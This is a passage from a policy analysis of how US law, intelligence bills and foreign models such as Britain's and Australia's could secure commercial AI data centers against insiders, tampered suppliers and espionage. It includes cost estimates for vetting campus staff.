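The 2026 defense act did more for the Pentagon's own use of AI than for commercial sites. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists a section that adds AI to the department's cybersecurity training. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, which lists provisions that Americans for Responsible Innovation supported, includes planning for very advanced AI and tracking the systems that intelligence agencies could reuse. These provisions differ from the group's later proposals for protecting the sector.

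The most relevant provision for fiscal 2027 is Section 701 of the Senate's intelligence bill. It would create a three-year pilot program for the NSA's AI Security Center to share intelligence and threat information with developers of the most advanced AI, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The center already has a similar assignment under NSPM-11, but a law would be harder to undo because a president can rescind a memorandum without Congress. The report's summary of the section mentions only developers, so a company that owns a data center's building or maintains its chillers might not receive the warnings.

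Other sections of that bill would help in smaller ways:

- The Commerce Department would get a counterintelligence office.
- Intelligence agencies would need a security assessment before buying certain Chinese technology, a rule that wouldn't bind data center owners.
- Intelligence officers could take fellowships at technology companies, then return to their agencies.
- The NSA center would give outside researchers a place to test the security of AI models.

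The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains sections on trade secrets and on what counts as an arm of a foreign government in an economic espionage case. Either could affect a future prosecution like Linwei Ding's, though even under a broader definition, prosecutors would still have to prove what the defendant knew or intended.

But the bill would also narrow what some agencies may do at home. It would restrict Homeland Security's intelligence office to matters with a foreign link and bar it from collecting information on US persons. These limits would protect people who protest against data centers, but would leave the threat from an angry American technician with no foreign sponsor almost entirely to his employer, the FBI and the police. Another section states that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena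 or internal security powers, which would limit what Clayton could do for AI companies as director.

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own bill on July 20, and its chairman said the bill focuses strongly on "the global AI race". The House and Senate would have to agree on one text before the NSA pilot became law.

The defense bill has gone further in the House than in the Senate. The House passed its version in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America’s Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). In the Senate, a vote to move toward debating the bill failed by 50 to 46 on July 14, as LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records, because it needed 60 votes. Members have submitted several proposals about AI security:

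- Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment on working together against hostile threats and AI security risks, according to the Congressional Record. Its definitions begin with antitrust law, which suggests that they want competing AI companies to be able to cooperate on security without legal trouble.
- A Senate text on GovInfo, the government's document site, covers theft through insiders and "covert affiliations", as well as compromised hardware and software suppliers. The supplier provision applies to AI that a company provides to the department concerned, so it too depends on government business.
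- An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would have officials study rules modeled on nuclear secrecy, and the value of a single, highly secure government project to build the most advanced AI.

The nuclear proposal most directly addresses the lack of a contract. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. A similar rule for AI would attach security duties to the model, whether or not its developer worked for the government. It could also shut many foreign researchers out of the work and make the model hard to sell to ordinary customers. The amendment only calls for a study, which is sensible given how serious these drawbacks could be.

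The defense bill was still unfinished on November 17, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and the parties disagree over military spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects the defense policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. An unrelated dispute could therefore delay a modest program to share warnings with AI companies.

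### Which duties and services are worth having?

The government gives cleared contractors help as well as orders. The table separates what agencies could offer now from what would probably need a contract or a law.

| Duty or service | Who supports it | What speaks against it | How it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named FBI contact | The agencies behind the 2024 sabotage warning advised companies to know theirs | Counterintelligence squads are short of people | Now |
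| Briefings for cleared staff | NSPM-11 allows agencies to share intelligence | Staff may be unable to tell colleagues what they learned | Now, for a few people |
| Vetting | NSPM-11 offers help, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants audits | Delay, intrusion into private lives, and many foreign employees | Help now, a general duty only by law |
| Supplier checks | IAPS | Higher prices and few alternative makers | Mapping now, bans by rule or contract |
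| Incident reporting | All three organizations | Bad publicity and overlapping reports | Voluntary now, a general duty by law |
| Joint exercises | American Security Project | Staff time, and a written record of weaknesses | Now |

A named contact and a yearly exercise cost too little to justify waiting for a law. The contact should know who owns the building, who owns the chips and who can let an agent in at night. The exercise can test whether those people answer the phone. The American Security Project wants the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centers to hold such exercises together, because a failure at the local water utility can shut down a data center even if the site itself is secure.

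Secret briefings are easier to arrange than they look, because Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for people at critical infrastructure companies without classified contracts. Two or three cleared people at each large AI company could receive a warning without the campus becoming a cleared site. But if they can't tell engineers which supplier is suspect, the engineers may keep installing its parts. IAPS therefore suggests giving companies declassified intelligence, which more people can use, although it is usually less detailed.

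Incident reporting would probably add the most new information. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require covered companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that puts it into effect was still unfinished in June 2026, according to the American Security Project. California's SB 53 already requires leading AI developers to report some incidents, but it covers the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury.

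Neither law clearly covers important warning signs such as an engineer's report that a stranger offered him money, or a batch of controllers that failed a test. IAPS includes near misses in its proposal, and a good reporting rule would extend this from hacking to bribery attempts and suspicious equipment. The rule would also need to keep reports confidential, since a company that expects its problem to become public will look for reasons not to report it.

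Legal protection for companies that share cyber warnings is also unstable. Congress let the main law lapse in September 2025, then renewed it only until September 30, 2026. Protection that lasts only a few months at a time makes it hard for companies to plan long-term programs.

### Where the comparison with defense plants fails

A defense plant usually has one dominant customer, which largely pays for the security through its contract prices. An AI campus may serve thousands of businesses that never asked for government-grade protection, so its owner would have to absorb the expense or pass it on to customers who could buy from a cheaper rival. Some of those customers are foreign companies, which may object if American inspectors can examine the machines that hold their data.

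Responsibility is also harder to assign. A facility clearance belongs to a company, whereas one campus may have a landlord, a chip owner, a model developer and dozens of contractors. The people who can copy the model's weights and the people who maintain the pumps may work for different companies, so a rule that covers only the landlord or only the model developer would miss one of these groups. Australia partly solves this by naming one responsible company for each site, which must manage the others through its contracts.

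The citizenship rule for clearances could cause AI companies to lose more knowledge than it protected, because they depend on foreign researchers. The rule would do less damage if it covered only work on the government's own classified systems.

AI sites also change faster than inspectors can revisit them. At its recent pace, DCSA would take longer to inspect all its cleared sites than a company takes to build one of the largest campuses. An inspector could approve a site's design and return to find different chips, owners and contractors. Reports of major changes would be more useful than a fixed inspection date.

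The lack of a classified contract is the largest obstacle, but it may not be a complete one. Amazon provides classified cloud services to American intelligence agencies, so at least part of the company is cleared. Depending on which part holds the clearance, Amazon's duty to report possible sabotage may already cover a commercial campus such as New Carlisle. The Pentagon could clarify this with brief guidance.

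### What about sites abroad?

The US government has even less authority over data centers in other countries. The FBI can't search a building in Norway or the UAE on its own authority, and local law determines which background checks an employer may run. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what security the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if someone disables one during a war.

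The United States has the most leverage through its supply of chips. IAPS suggests using export licenses to discourage Chinese components in data centers, and the government could use the same licenses to require a security standard. The Senate Intelligence Committee bill would have the Director of National Intelligence analyze the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a license to export AI technology. That would let intelligence agencies raise concerns about a data center's owner, contractors or host government.

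A license gives the United States the most leverage before the chips arrive, because afterward it can refuse further shipments but can't easily recover the chips already delivered. Strict conditions may also push customers toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba, though the American Security Project argues that good security could instead be a reason to buy American. Background checks can't stop attacks like the drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, so agreements about air defense and emergency access matter at least as much in dangerous regions.

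### Two working alternatives: Britain and Australia

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, its first new designation since 2015. The category includes both ordinary data centers and AI sites. The decision gave the industry a dedicated team of officials, priority access to security agencies and better coordination with emergency services during an incident. On its own, it created no general duty to vet workers or inspect suppliers.

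The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would cover data centers with at least 1 megawatt of capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. Operators would have to take proportionate steps to manage risks, give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. For the most serious failures, regulators could fine a company up to £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They could also place duties directly on certain critical suppliers.

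Britain's basic threshold is a hundredth of the one that the American Security Project recommends. The low threshold makes sense for a bill meant to keep hospitals and banks online, because a small data center can matter a great deal to one hospital. But it would be a poor guide for assigning scarce counterintelligence officers. The bill also isn't a counterintelligence program, since it deals mainly with computer systems and continuity of service.

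Australia's rules address insiders and tampered parts more directly. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the company responsible for a covered data center must have a written program for managing four kinds of hazard: cyber, personnel, supply chain, and physical or natural. The company must also identify its critical workers and assess whether they are suitable. Critical workers are those who have access to the site's critical parts and whose absence or misconduct could seriously damage the site. To assess them, the company may use a government service that checks identity, criminal history and security concerns, or another method.

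The program must also reduce, as far as reasonably practicable, the risk that a supplier misuses its access or that the site depends too heavily on one source. The company's board must approve an annual report to the government, and the company must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. Since a 2024 amendment, officials have been able to order a company to fix a seriously deficient program.

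These duties don't depend on classified information, so Australia has shown that a country can regulate vetting and suppliers at commercial data centers. But the law only covers data centers that mainly serve governments or that handle important data for other critical infrastructure companies. A campus that only trained a commercial chatbot could fall outside both this law and an American rule tied to federal contracts.

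There is little public evidence that either country's rules work, and neither government has published figures on whether they have stopped an insider or a tampered delivery. Britain's designation is only two years old. Australian companies largely write their own programs, so a yearly report can show that a company has a plan but not that it works. Australia's approach is still the better starting point for an American law because it covers people and suppliers and lets the company concentrate on the workers who could do the most harm.

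### Vetting 3,400 people or 150

A hypothetical gigawatt campus might have 400 staff and 3,000 contractors. The owner could seek government-style vetting for all 3,400 people, or only for the 150 who can copy model weights, change the cooling and power controls, approve software updates or issue badges.

DCSA changes its prices from year to year, so the table uses round figures of $500 for a secret-level investigation and $6,000 for a top secret one, close to what it has charged federal agencies in recent years. An AI company can't buy these investigations itself, since DCSA does them for people with a government sponsor. Vetting to this standard might cost about this much if the government extended it to AI sites.

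| | Everyone, secret level | Everyone, top secret level | 150 people, top secret level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of checks | $1.7 million | $20.4 million | $900,000 |
| New people each year, if 4,000 contractors or 30 people in sensitive posts need replacing | $2 million | $24 million | $180,000 |
| Investigations at 50 similar sites | 170,000 | 170,000 | 7,500 |

Money isn't the main difficulty. Based on Epoch AI's figures for idle campuses, delaying a campus's opening by one day would cost more than top-secret-level background investigations for everyone.

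The delay is a much bigger problem. In late 2024, a new top secret clearance took about eight months on average, and secret clearances were generally faster but could still take months. A contractor who needs an electrician for six weeks can't wait that long. If the owner let people start work while their checks were pending, many would finish the job and leave before DCSA completed the checks.

Vetting 150 people is easier because most hold long-term posts. The owner could begin the checks during construction and keep each person away from the most sensitive systems until they were cleared. It would still need another way to vet foreign employees, such as a check that doesn't require citizenship, run by an agency that could look for threats to their families or hidden ties to a government.

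Investigating everyone also creates a large collection of sensitive files. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, and officials blamed China. A foreign intelligence service could use similar files on workers at an AI campus to identify technicians who are in debt and try to recruit them.

Even after vetting all 3,400 people, the owner would still be exposed to those who changed later, since few of the insiders in the 2013 British study had joined intending to do harm. A full investigation can find debts or foreign pressure that might eventually cause trouble, but it can't predict a future quarrel with a manager.

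The smaller program leaves 3,250 people without a deep check. Some of them will walk past transformers, cables and pumps, and one might follow a colleague into a sensitive room. The owner would have to keep these workers in limited areas or escort them. With 100 unvetted workers in sensitive areas at once and one escort for every five, the owner would need 20 escorts on each shift. The list of 150 also has to be based on actual access rather than rank, so it would include a junior contractor with an old administrator password and might leave out a vice president who never enters the site.

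A basic check of identity and criminal history for the other 3,250 would cover part of the gap. The checks would usually take days and would cost $325,000 in total, assuming $100 each. They might reveal a false identity or a recent conviction for sabotage, though North Korean workers have passed such checks using identities stolen from Americans.

Neither program covers a supplier's engineer who services the cooling controls remotely from another country. He never needs a badge, so he may not be counted among the 3,400. The owner can add his job to the list of sensitive posts, or keep his connection closed until one of the 150 opens it and watches what he does.
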